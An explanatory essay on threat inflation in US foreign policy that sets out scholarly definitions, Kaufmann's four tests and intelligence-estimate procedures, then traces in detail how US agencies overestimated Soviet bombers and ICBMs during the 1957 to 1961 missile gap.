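# Threat Inflation in US Foreign Policy, from the Missile Gap to Iraq and Claims of Frontier AI Theft

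## What threat inflation means and how to recognise it

Threat inflation means portraying a foreign danger as greater in scope or urgency than a disinterested analysis of the evidence at the time would support. A disinterested analyst has no budget, election or war plan that depends on the answer. The term comes from political science, and most of the writing on it concerns the United States. It came into popular use after President George W. Bush's administration argued for invading Iraq in 2003, claiming that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was close to having nuclear ones. Searchers found none of these weapons after the war.

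The usual starting point is Thrall and Cramer's definition in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (2009), a collection of essays on the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create alarm that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Public fear that arises without elite persuasion does not count. The definition covers leaders who are sincerely too frightened as well as those who lie. Thrall and Cramer admit that many scholars, including several of their own contributors, find the wording imperfect, and they offer it as a baseline for comparing rival explanations.

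Jack Snyder, who studies why great powers overreach, earlier used the term "myths of empire" for much the same thing. He defines these myths as assertions that favour adventurous foreign policies but would lose credibility under "rigorous, disinterested, public evaluation". Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, quotes that definition and treats it as essentially equivalent to part of his own.

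### The marketplace of ideas

Snyder's word "public" points to the marketplace-of-ideas theory, which Kaufmann draws from Snyder and the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. According to this theory, mature democracies make better foreign policy than other governments because anyone who pushes for a war there must defend the reasons in public. The press, independent experts and opposition parties then examine the evidence, and unfounded or self-serving arguments lose.

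Somebody must also have a reason to listen, and Snyder argues that the median voter does. If citizens are ranked by their willingness to fight and a majority decides, the person in the middle determines the outcome. That person would bear part of the burden of a war and gain little from one fought for a narrow interest, so has good reason to be suspicious. Kaufmann notes that Snyder claims only that democracies correct their errors quickly once experience exposes them. But Kaufmann thinks the median-voter logic commits Snyder to the stronger claim that bad arguments should usually fail before anyone acts on them.

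Van Evera is also one of the theory's sceptics. Van Evera (2002), in *Why States Believe Foolish Ideas*, starts from Kenneth Waltz's argument that states learn to adapt to the international system because it harms or destroys those that don't. He accepts this with a qualification, and his subtitle, "Non-Self-Evaluation By States And Societies", suggests that the problem is a failure to evaluate themselves. Kaufmann borrows his term "non-evaluation" for a debate in which those in power ignore or suppress internal assessments that contradict their policy and use their influence over the press to keep attention on their own case. He thinks this happened in the Iraq debate. Krebs and Kaufmann (2005), in *Correspondence*, give competing explanations of the marketplace's role in that debate.

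If the theory held without exception, inflated claims would die in debate and nobody would need a method for spotting them.

### Capability and intention

Most claims about a threat combine a judgment about capability, which is what a country could do with its forces, with one about intention, which is what its leaders mean to do. Factories and test flights leave evidence that outsiders can photograph or count, but only a few people know what the leaders intend, and that can change within hours.

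The American intelligence agencies' joint estimate on Iraq of October 2002 was alarming about Iraq's capabilities but fairly calm about its intentions. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 briefing for Congress, reproduces the agencies' judgment that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. Kaufmann reports that the agencies also thought Hussein was unlikely to use them against the United States unprovoked. A speaker who repeats only the first judgment inflates the threat, even if they report that judgment accurately.

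Quoting only one of two judgements in the agencies' 2007 estimate on Iran also leaves a false impression. The agencies judged with high confidence that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, and with moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

### Kaufmann's four tests

Kaufmann distinguishes threat inflation from what he calls ordinary conservatism, the habit of leaning somewhat to the safe side. He lists four signs of threat inflation, joined by "or", so any one is enough. He argues that the Bush administration's claims about Iraq showed all four.

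**Implausible claims.** The claim lies outside "the range of ambiguity that disinterested experts would credit as plausible". For example, specialists with no stake in the matter might estimate that a neighbour has between ten and twenty submarines, while the navy minister tells parliament that it has fifty. A figure of twenty would be pessimistic but still plausible.

**A pattern of worst cases.** Each claim may be defensible on its own, and the inflation shows only when the claims are taken together. Suppose a ministry has to judge four unrelated things about a rival: its tank output, its grain reserves, the range of its new missile and the loyalty of its generals. Experts consider five answers to each question equally likely, and the ministry announces the most alarming one each time. The chance that the worst answer is true on all four questions is (1/5)⁴, or one in 625. This calculation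 holds only if the questions are independent. A rival that has decided on war may well be building more tanks and storing more grain at once, so Kaufmann restricts the test to issues with little or no logical connection. Worst-case framing means building a main claim this way, from the most threatening plausible value of each uncertain factor.

One sign of threat inflation is a **double standard**, in which officials demand more proof for reassuring claims than for frightening ones. Suppose two defectors of equal rank leave the same factory without documents. One says that it makes nerve gas, and the foreign minister quotes him in a speech. The other says that it makes pesticide, and the ministry will not believe him without papers. Officials may have an honest reason to treat two sources differently, such as one having lied before, so the comparison has to be between similar sources.

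**Circular reasoning** uses a conclusion to support the evidence for it. For example, officials might say that a closed port must hold landing craft, which nobody has seen, because the country plans to invade, and then cite the landing craft as proof of the plan. Kaufmann's real example is the argument that Hussein's hostility showed that he had the weapons, when the supposed weapons were the evidence of his hostility.

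### Error, caution, exaggeration and deception

An alarming statement that later looks foolish can have four causes, which people often confuse. In a hypothetical case, the evidence fits anything from ten to forty enemy missiles, with twenty most likely, and the true number, which nobody learns for years, is eight.

Suppose an analyst estimates that a rival has twenty missiles and gives a range, but the true number proves lower. The analyst has overestimated the threat, but the error is honest. A general who accepts the estimate but builds shelters against forty missiles is being cautious. A minister who reads only the worst reports for months, comes to believe there are a hundred missiles and says so on television is exaggerating sincerely. Another minister who believes there are twenty but says there are a hundred is being deceptive. Only the two ministers have inflated the threat, because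 nothing they had when they spoke supported their claim. This would be true even if the number turned out to be a hundred.

Whether a single forecast came true does not settle whether it inflated the threat. An agency that gives an attack a 30 per cent chance is not shown to be wrong when no attack comes. Its percentages can only be tested over many judgments, where events rated at 70 per cent should happen about 70 per cent of the time. Officials do badly on this test even when they are not deceiving anyone. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". But overconfidence can make an estimate too low as easily as too high, so it explains error in general better than it explains a series of errors that all overstate the threat.

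An overestimate can even reduce support for a war. In late 1990, American intelligence assessments predicted that a campaign to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. According to the Congressional Research Service, several senators voted against the war largely for that reason, but the ground fighting ended within days. A former committee staff member attributed the error to missing information about the American side, such as the plan to use stealth aircraft, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone inflated the estimate.

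A government can act cautiously against a threat without raising its estimate of how likely the threat is. Suppose an attack has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would do $100 billion of damage, and a defence that would prevent all of it costs $2 billion. The defence is worth buying because its expected saving is $5 billion, and the government can say openly that the attack will probably never come. Such insurance has a real purpose. Van Evera's lecture notes, *What Were They Thinking?*, list underestimating another country's hostility as a cause of war, along with exaggerating it.

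Caution becomes threat inflation when someone presents a worst-case estimate as fact. The general's figure of forty missiles, meant for planning shelters, becomes "they have forty missiles" in a speech. The number is still plausible, but the certainty is unjustified. Kaufmann describes the same change in claims about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Before inspectors returned in November 2002, many experts thought Iraq probably had active programmes. Officials could reasonably have said the same, but they claimed to know it.

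Sincere exaggeration is harder to tell from deception, because the difference depends on what the speaker believed. A study by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, gives two early Cold War cases. General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Berlin, admitted years later that his superiors had asked him for a cable in 1948 warning that war could come with "dramatic suddenness", although nothing in Moscow's posture pointed to one. That looks like deception, at least on the part of whoever asked for the cable. Secretary of State Dean Acheson later said of NSC 68, the 1950 policy paper that called for a huge military build-up, that the administration had to make its case "clearer than truth". The Cato study rightly counts this as deliberate inflation, but Acheson may have believed in the danger while knowingly overstating the evidence for it, which would make him neither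 fully sincere nor simply deceptive. An unnamed Bush official described something similar when he told ABC News that the administration had not lied about Iraqi weapons, and that "it was just a matter of emphasis".

Threat inflation can be recognised without settling the question of motive, because Kaufmann's tests compare claims with evidence. Motive does matter for assigning blame and choosing a remedy, since better analysis may help a minister who is frightened but will not stop one who is dishonest.

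### How agencies put a judgment, and a dissent, on record

Judging a claim by what people knew at the time requires a record of what they knew. The most formal such record in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint written judgment by the intelligence agencies that includes their dissents. The first NIE appeared in November 1950 and was about the Philippines.

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, now runs the process of producing National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). According to the Congressional Research Service, the Council circulates terms of reference that set the questions and divide the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies review it together, and then the agency heads and the Director formally consider it. NIEs cover only foreign developments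 and do not compare foreign forces with American ones.

Intelligence agencies' disagreements appear in the text of an estimate or in its footnotes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)*, the law requires the Council to produce estimates "including alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community", though the Council decides when that is appropriate. A CIA document on the procedure describes a broader right to dissent, under which any agency may disagree with any or all parts of an estimate. According to the same document, policymakers take no part in the analysis.

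Kent (1975), who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates for much of the early Cold War, described how agencies handled disagreements over a draft estimate. Their representatives argued over it paragraph by paragraph. When the chairman saw a real disagreement, he tried to isolate it and make the representative behind it state a dissent, rather than blur the text until everyone could sign. That representative's chief then decided whether to take the dissent, written as a footnote, into the final meeting. One director remarked that a dissenter could write anything in the footnote, even the Lord's Prayer, but in practice "I told you so" and remarks about colleagues' sanity were unwelcome.

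Where a dissent appeared mattered as much as how it was worded. One dissenter wanted a footnote of several hundred words under the conclusions at the front of a Soviet military estimate, because many readers stopped there. The chairman made him shorten it and refer readers to the full version in the body. An official can therefore quote an estimate's conclusion without noticing a recorded dissent.

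The time spent on an estimate also mattered. Kent reckoned that an ordinary estimate took six to eight weeks and that the big ones on the Soviet military often took six to eight months. The agencies produced the 2002 estimate on Iraq in four weeks.

### Whether a disinterested standard exists

Every definition so far relies on the word "disinterested", and some scholars think it does not provide a workable standard. Thrall and Cramer set out the argument made by realists, who explain foreign policy by the insecurity of states with no authority above them. On this view, leaders cannot know another government's intentions. Intelligence is thin and fits several readings, and it is mostly impossible to decide at the time which of them are implausible. Critics identify the inflation with hindsight. Realists consider it responsible for a leader to dwell on the worst case. Even with inspectors in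 Iraq in 2003, they argue, nobody could have been sure that the country had no hidden weapons.

Scholars also have not agreed on how to identify and measure threats. *The geopolitical threat index*, a research note, addresses this problem with a measure that a machine-learning model derives from *New York Times* summaries from 1861 to 2017. The index cannot settle the dispute because it tracks how threatening elites judged other countries to be, so a successful campaign of threat inflation would raise it.

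The realists are right that no neutral party can supply the one correct answer, but not all of Kaufmann's tests need a neutral judge of the threat. Readers can find circular reasoning in the argument itself and a double standard by comparing two sources. Calling a claim implausible, or a worst case, does require a judgment about where the plausible range ends, and it helps that people with different interests often made that judgment at the time.

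Recorded dissents are the best evidence of this kind, since the dissenters saw much the same secret material as the majority. In October 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau declined to project a timeline for an Iraqi nuclear effort that it did not see happening. It also concluded that some aluminium tubes, central to the case that Iraq was enriching uranium, were not for nuclear use. A dissent shows that an informed reader could disagree, not that the dissenter was right. Agencies also have their own interests. Kent mentions "self-serving footnotes", and the Congressional Research Service warns that agency perspectives can influence judgments that affect the size and shape of American forces.

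Silence is harder to interpret than dissent, because an estimate without dissenting footnotes may mean that analysts agreed or that nobody wanted to write one. In 2026 it is harder to tell which than it was before. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and the withdrawal of security clearances are teaching analysts that they can protect their jobs only by keeping quiet. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025 and has taken part in some again in recent months.

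A second way to recognise threat inflation is to compare a claim with the estimates of rival agencies and allied governments. Kaufmann collects the estimates current in autumn 2002 of how long Iraq would need to make enough fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. The CIA estimated four to eight years, and the Defense Department five or more, with foreign help. The British government thought Iraq would need at least five years if sanctions ended or failed, and could not build a weapon while sanctions worked. Vice President Dick Cheney's warning that Hussein would have nuclear weapons "fairly soon" is hard to reconcile with any of these estimates. However, they assume that Iraq made its own material. The CIA also allowed in a paper at the time that Iraq might build a bomb within a year if it imported the material. Kaufmann considers this unlikely and says there was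 no evidence that Iraq was actively looking for material to import.

Agencies can also agree and all be wrong. The Congressional Research Service notes that the belief that Iraq was rebuilding its banned weapons programmes was pervasive among analysts in America and abroad, and even some senior Iraqi officers thought the weapons existed. The statement that Iraq probably had chemical weapons, taken by itself, was wrong but not inflated compared with allied estimates.

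Archives are the last source of evidence. The adversary's papers show whether an estimate was correct. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom the Cato study quotes, observed that the Soviet archives had yet to reveal serious plans for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe, which is good evidence that the West overestimated the threat. Establishing whether anyone inflated it requires Western files and memoirs, which can show what officials had read when they spoke. No Soviet document, for example, could have revealed how Clay's cable came to be written. Western records tend to become public late. The US government declassified the dissents to the 2002 Iraq estimate in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

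## Worst-case estimates without evidence: the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The missile gap was the belief, common in the United States between 1957 and 1961, that the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles so fast that it would soon have several times as many as America. In late 1957, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have up to 500 by mid-1961. It had four launchers by then. The US government has since released the estimates, the dissents and the CIA's own post-mortems, so we can now trace how mostly honest analysts got the number so wrong.

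The intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could carry a nuclear warhead about 5,500 nautical miles, and there was no defence against it. Officials argued hard about the number of Soviet missiles because American retaliation depended heavily on bombers at unprotected air bases. A handful of missiles could devastate American cities, but a couple of hundred, arriving together, might also destroy most of the bombers on the ground and so tempt Moscow to strike first.

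### The bomber gap

The same agencies had already made a similar mistake about aircraft. On Soviet Aviation Day in July 1955, American air attachés in Moscow counted 28 new long-range bombers, called Bisons, flying past in three formations. Air Force intelligence assumed the Soviets had built about twice as many as they had shown. Some analysts later suspected the same aircraft had flown past twice, though nobody has confirmed it.

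Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of documents and essays, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how Air Force analysts estimated Soviet bomber production. The analysts worked out the floor space of the Moscow bomber factory from captured German photographs. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that its output would rise along a "learning curve" borrowed from American aircraft makers, and that a second factory would open once the first reached its peak. They also assumed that Moscow wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers, and their factory calculations produced about the same number.

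Analysts in the CIA's economic division, who knew how Soviet factories numbered their goods, looked at the tail numbers in the attachés' photographs. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force's estimate depended on batches of ten. Garthoff's history of the CIA's work, *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, reports that the agencies had projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 equipped as tankers.

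Kaplan argues that the agencies' bomber figures rested on the belief that Moscow wanted a huge force aimed at the United States, and that the agencies could give up those figures in 1957 because they could keep the belief by turning to missiles.

### From 500 missiles to four launchers

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. Until then, the American agencies had expected the Soviet Union to have its first ten operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which Garthoff considers nearly correct. After Sputnik, they predicted an earlier date. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a briefing of 11 December, gives mid-1958 to mid-1959.

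*The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the CIA estimate behind that briefing, added that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first ten, and 500 "about two or at most three years" after the first ten. Taken literally, that puts the 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962, but the CIA later summarised it as mid-1960 to mid-1961.

The agencies chose 500 missiles as their definition of a "substantial" Soviet capability, then asked whether the Soviet economy could support a force of that size. They estimated the cost of four ways of basing the missiles, from simple surface sites at $2.2 billion to heavily protected underground sites at $3.5 billion, and judged all four affordable. In paragraph 31, they wrote that they had picked the figures "arbitrarily" and had no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning this programme. But the CIA also circulated the conclusions without the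 discussion that contained paragraph 31. Readers of the short version could learn from a footnote that 500 was an arbitrary definition, but not that the agencies had no evidence of such a programme.

Kaplan has another explanation for the number. He thinks the Air Force took its forecast of 500 bombers and replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs". The match is suspicious, but people also often pick round numbers like 500 when they choose arbitrarily.

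The agencies' next important estimate, from February 1960, is now public as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid–1964*. They no longer thought that the Soviet Union was running a crash programme, and they forecast 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961. In August 1960 they could not agree on a single forecast, so they printed three possible programmes and recorded which one each agency preferred. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the mid-1961 figures for each. Bird and Bird reprint a history by CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter that includes the June 1961 figures. The estimates fell sharply in September 1961, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

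| Date of estimate | Main estimate for mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 missiles | no dissent on the number | no dissent on the number |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | 185 | towards the low end of the range |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (as of September) | about 50 | no dissent on the number |
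| Actual number | 4 | | |

The drop between the first two rows looks steeper than it was, because the agencies counted missiles in 1957 and launchers from 1960. The force whose cost they estimated in 1957 had two missiles for every launcher, so 500 missiles meant about 250 launchers. Launchers are harder to build than missiles, and they limit how many missiles a country can fire at once.

In February 1960 the Air Force's figure of 185 for mid-1961 was within the agreed range. The Air Force disagreed with the majority about later years and, above all, about Soviet aims. The majority thought Moscow wanted enough missiles to deter an attack or to strike first if war seemed certain. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought it wanted "decisive military superiority", and he forecast 640 launchers by mid-1963. The others expected 350 to 450, and the actual number was 91.

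By August 1960 the forecasts for mid-1963 had spread further apart. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* gives forecasts of 700 launchers from the Air Force, 400 from Director of Central Intelligence Allen Dulles, and 200 from the Army and Navy. Garthoff's history wrongly attributes the 700 to the CIA. Even the Army and Navy forecast more than twice the true number. The agencies first got mid-1963 right in September 1961, when they forecast 75 to 125 launchers. The Air Force dissented again, forecasting about 250.

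The true number was small because the first Soviet ICBM, which American analysts called the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It was huge, it needed a lot of support equipment, and its super-cold fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. In an estimate written after the controversy and published by the State Department, the agencies put the total deployment at four launchers in one place. They concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better missile, a decision that American radar could not detect by tracking test flights.

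### Why the analysts gave numbers anyway

In February 1961 Sherman Kent, whose office drafted the estimates, dictated a note to prepare Dulles for briefings to Congress. The draft survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Kent wrote that the agencies had fairly good evidence on Soviet missile tests. They believed they had detected virtually every successful launch, and from the flights they could work out the missile's range, propulsion and guidance, and estimate its accuracy within tolerable margins. But the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal".

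Kent added that the analysts would have preferred to leave out the number of missiles. With a less important weapon, they could have waited for better evidence. But the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not counter, and so, he wrote, "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers". Defence planners had to decide how many missiles to buy and how fast to protect the bomber bases, and they would have used some number even if the agencies had not supplied one.

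Without direct evidence, the agencies reasoned from what Soviet planners ought to want. In February 1960 they calculated how many missiles Moscow would need to knock out the American bomber bases and other retaliatory forces, and based their forecast partly on that number. They also considered factory output. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end of the forecast assumed one missile plant and the high end assumed two. By August the agencies had repeated the calculation of Soviet needs and found that the results depended too heavily on the assumptions to be reliable. Yet Dulles's forecast barely changed. He now predicted about 150 missiles for mid-1961, within the earlier range of 140 to 200, and 400 for mid-1963, the midpoint of the earlier range for that date.

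Kent was frank about this in his note, but it was an unpublished draft for a handful of officials. A reader can't tell from a figure such as "140 to 200" whether it rests on photographs or on guesses about what a Soviet general would want. Although nobody had measured anything, the range looks like a margin of error around a measurement.

### What an empty photograph proves

In November 1968 Howard Stoertz, a senior CIA official, wrote a talking paper on the missile gap for possible use with the incoming administration. He conceded that the agencies had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force. He explained that they had followed the rule that a lack of firm evidence of Soviet missile deployments did not mean there were none. The rule is logically correct, but it becomes a weaker reason to suspect undetected missiles as the search for them becomes more thorough.

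Suppose the Soviet Union has ten missile sites in random places and American cameras have covered a tenth of its territory. The chance of missing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent, so finding none is only weak evidence that ten sites do not exist. If the cameras have covered half the territory, the chance falls to 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024, and finding none is strong evidence.

For most of the controversy, analysts had photographs from the U-2, a high-flying spy plane, of the test ranges but not of most places where missiles might be deployed. President Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the argument because the Soviets had protested and he hoped for arms control talks. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2, and the flights ended. It had been heading for two suspected missile sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and both turned out to be real.

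Analysts could also look beyond photographs for evidence of Soviet missile deployment. In spring 1960 a working group from several agencies reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed one, the already known test range, and classed four as possible and none as probable. CIA analysts also asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles in the United States. From the answers, Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers. An effort of that size ought to have left traces in travellers' and defectors' reports and in intercepted messages, but nobody had found any. Parkinson and Potter write that limited U-2 coverage could explain the missing launch sites but not the absence of these traces.

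In August 1960, the Army's intelligence chief formally argued that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that "its rejection as insufficient leads to unrealistic over-estimation". This was a strong argument, but his colleagues left it in a footnote.

The agencies also disagreed about what the tests showed. The Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959. CIA, Army and Navy analysts thought the pause meant there were unsolved problems, while Air Force analysts thought the problems had been solved and the missiles were about to be deployed. In August 1959 Dulles asked a panel of outside missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft to reassess the programme. A year earlier the panel had expected 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959, but there had been 15 by the time it met. It concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, but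 still thought 400 to 500 missiles could be operational by late 1962. Like the agencies, the panel assumed that if the Soviets kept testing the SS-6, they meant to deploy it widely.

Satellites improved the chances of finding any Soviet missiles. Corona, a secret American programme to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, succeeded on its fourteenth attempt in August 1960. That one mission brought back more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights. The next successful mission, in December, photographed Plesetsk. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his case officers that Premier Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing and that his great missile force hardly existed. Parkinson and Potter say that Penkovsky's word alone would not have been enough. In June the agencies wrote that they still could not tell whether they had found so little because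 they had not seen enough or because there was little to find.

By September, analysts judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missile sites were most likely. They listed five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of which they had never suspected. The old rule was right to a small extent, since unsuspected sites did exist, but the coverage was now too good for dozens more to be hidden. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only a guide to how confident the analysts could be, because Soviet planners did not choose sites at random. They put them in woods and near railways that could bring in the equipment. If the unphotographed areas had suited missiles better than the photographed ones, the analysts could have missed more sites.

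The Air Force still insisted on an estimate of about 50 launchers. Day's *Of myths and missiles* describes Air Force analysts and generals insisting throughout the dispute that hundreds of missiles could be in places nobody had yet looked. They had predicted hundreds of launchers without requiring a confirmed launch site, but they wanted nearly complete coverage before accepting a low number. Kaufmann lists this double standard as a sign of threat inflation.

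### How caution turns into a wrong number

Most of the people who produced these figures were trying to be careful. Garthoff explains that they thought an underestimate could lead to disaster, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance.

Suppose that every missile by which an estimate falls short costs the country u, and every missile by which it overshoots costs o. An analyst considers raising the estimate by one missile. If the true number is higher than the estimate, the change saves u. If it is not, the change wastes o. Let p be the probability that the true number is no higher than the estimate. The change is worth making as long as (1 − p) × u is greater than p × o, and the two sides become equal when

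p = u / (u + o).

If u is the harm from each unit of shortfall and o is the harm from each unit of excess, the best single number to plan with is the one that has a u/(u + o) chance of being high enough. When a shortfall is nine times as harmful as an equal excess, that number is the 90th percentile. An analyst who thinks every number from 0 to 200 is equally likely would put the middle at 100 but should tell the planners 180.

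A general planning shelters should use the figure of 180 missiles, but a senator who takes it as the most likely number overestimates by 80. The Army, which usually gave the lowest estimates, used the same reasoning in August 1960. Its intelligence chief thought that at the start of the year the Soviets could have fired only a few ICBMs in an emergency, probably from the test range, but that for planning purposes it was "prudent to assume" they had a working force.

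The result also depends on the nine-to-one ratio, which nobody in the 1950s calculated. At three to one the best number falls to 150, and at one to one it is 100. Garthoff gives a reason to think that overestimates did more harm than the analysts supposed. The analysts treated the size of the Soviet force as fixed, but Moscow might build more missiles in response to an American build-up. An overestimate that set off such a build-up could then help create the threat it had described.

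Cautious assumptions distort an estimate more when analysts combine several of them. Suppose the size of a missile force depends on four independent factors: factory space, output per square metre, the speed of site construction and the supply of trained crews. If analysts set each factor at its 90th percentile, each true value has a one in ten chance of matching or exceeding its estimate, but the chance that all four do is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

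The total is less extreme than that, because an unusually high value for one factor can make up for an ordinary value of another. If the four factors multiply together, and each follows a bell curve of the same width on a logarithmic scale, the true total would reach the padded one about once in 190 cases. An analyst told to plan for the one-in-ten case would still have overshot it badly without noticing, because each step looked like the same modest allowance for risk.

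The bomber estimate was a chain of this kind, which assumed two shifts, a learning curve and a second factory. These assumptions were not independent, since a government determined to have 500 bombers would both run two shifts and build another factory. But the analysts had only assumed that the Soviet government was this determined. They inferred its forces from its hostile aims, as the outside critics known as Team B would do in 1976.

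### The British comparison

British estimates of the Soviet ICBM programme between 1957 and 1961 were more accurate than American ones, although both drew on very similar, and perhaps the same, raw intelligence. If two groups of analysts reach different totals from much the same radar tracks and defector reports, they probably made different assumptions.

The British were not better at estimating in general. For most of the same period, their figures for Soviet medium-range missiles, the kind that could hit Britain, were relatively poor, while the American figures were good. The satellite photographs of 1961 supported the existing American estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, even as they discredited the ICBM estimate. Analysts in both countries were also slow to abandon their assumptions.

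The American Army and Navy provide a second, closer comparison, since their analysts sat on the same committees as the Air Force's. They had an interest in lower estimates, because a large Soviet missile force was an argument for giving more of the defence budget to the Air Force and less to them. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and say that the footnotes served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth, but their motives gave a reader in 1960 no more reason to trust them than to trust the Air Force. Their argument about negative evidence was a better reason to take them seriously.

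### From secret estimates to a public gap

Stoertz maintains in his talking paper that the estimates "contributed to" the missile gap crisis but did not cause it. He points out that the agencies did not publish their figures or compare Soviet forces with American ones. This is the CIA's defence of itself, and it is partly fair, because a gap is a difference between two numbers and the agencies supplied only the Soviet one.

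Journalists and politicians put the two together. *The Growing Missile Gap*, an article in the CIA's files, repeats year-by-year forecasts that the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop had published and attributed to American intelligence estimates: no American ICBMs against 100 Soviet ones in 1959, 30 against 500 in 1960, and 70 against 1,000 in 1961. The American figures are close to the official schedule, which Kaplan gives as 24 missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961. The Soviet figure for 1961 is twice the largest number in the December 1957 estimate, but it matches what Kaplan says some intelligence officers in Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, privately thought possible.

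The comparison would have been lopsided even with accurate figures, because it set what the US government planned to build against the most Moscow could build. It also counted only ICBMs, which left out American bombers and the missile submarines then under construction. The United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, according to Bird and Bird.

Leaks also tended to favour the largest figures. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* observes that people can stress the highest or lowest number in an estimate's range for political reasons. In 1958 some Air Force officers suspected that the CIA was hiding Soviet missile tests from Dulles. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made America's Atlas ICBM, passed the story to his former boss, Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Secretary of the Air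 Force who was preparing to run for president. Symington took it to Dulles in person.

Khrushchev encouraged the alarm. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". His claims impressed both the newspapers and the CIA, whose analysts accepted as fact in a June 1959 paper that mass production had begun. They had used a boast meant to frighten Americans as evidence in a secret assessment, so anyone who later compared the assessment with Khrushchev's speeches would have found that the two agreed.

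In January 1960 the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap. A year earlier his predecessor, Neil McElroy, had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Gates explained that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a joint hearing on 29 January, asked why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles replied that the new figures reflected more evidence as well as a new method, and the committee's lawyer cross-examined him.

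Gates was right that capability and intention are different questions, and the 1957 figure of 500 was an estimate of capability alone. But Johnson had reason to be suspicious. The new forecast of 140 to 200 Soviet launchers in mid-1961 was still two or three times the 65 missiles that America planned to have. Gates had also changed the method before announcing that the problem had gone, which was unlikely to persuade many people even though the new method was better.

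### What Kennedy had been told

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Day disproves one popular version of the story, in which Kennedy did so in good faith because he had no access to the secret intelligence. On 23 July 1960 Dulles briefed Kennedy at home for a little over two hours, and by Dulles's account the subjects included Soviet missiles and bombers. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles answered that this was a question for the Defense Department.

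Dulles's briefing does not prove that Kennedy knew the gap was false. Day writes that CIA analysts believed the Soviets had no more than a dozen ICBMs, but that was only the force they thought already existed, which the agencies put at about ten on 1 January 1960. The estimate current on the day of the briefing also predicted 35 on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. Day quotes no figures from Dulles's letter about the briefing, but if Dulles passed on the official forecast, Kennedy heard that the Soviet Union would soon be well ahead. Stoertz confirms that the forecast for mid-1961 had not changed much by election day.

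A candidate who warned of a future gap was therefore repeating what the government's own agencies believed, but a claim that the Soviets already had a large lead went beyond that. Kennedy could also have asked how good the evidence was, and Dulles could have told him without being asked. Kent's note admitting that the evidence on deployment was fragmentary came three months after the election.

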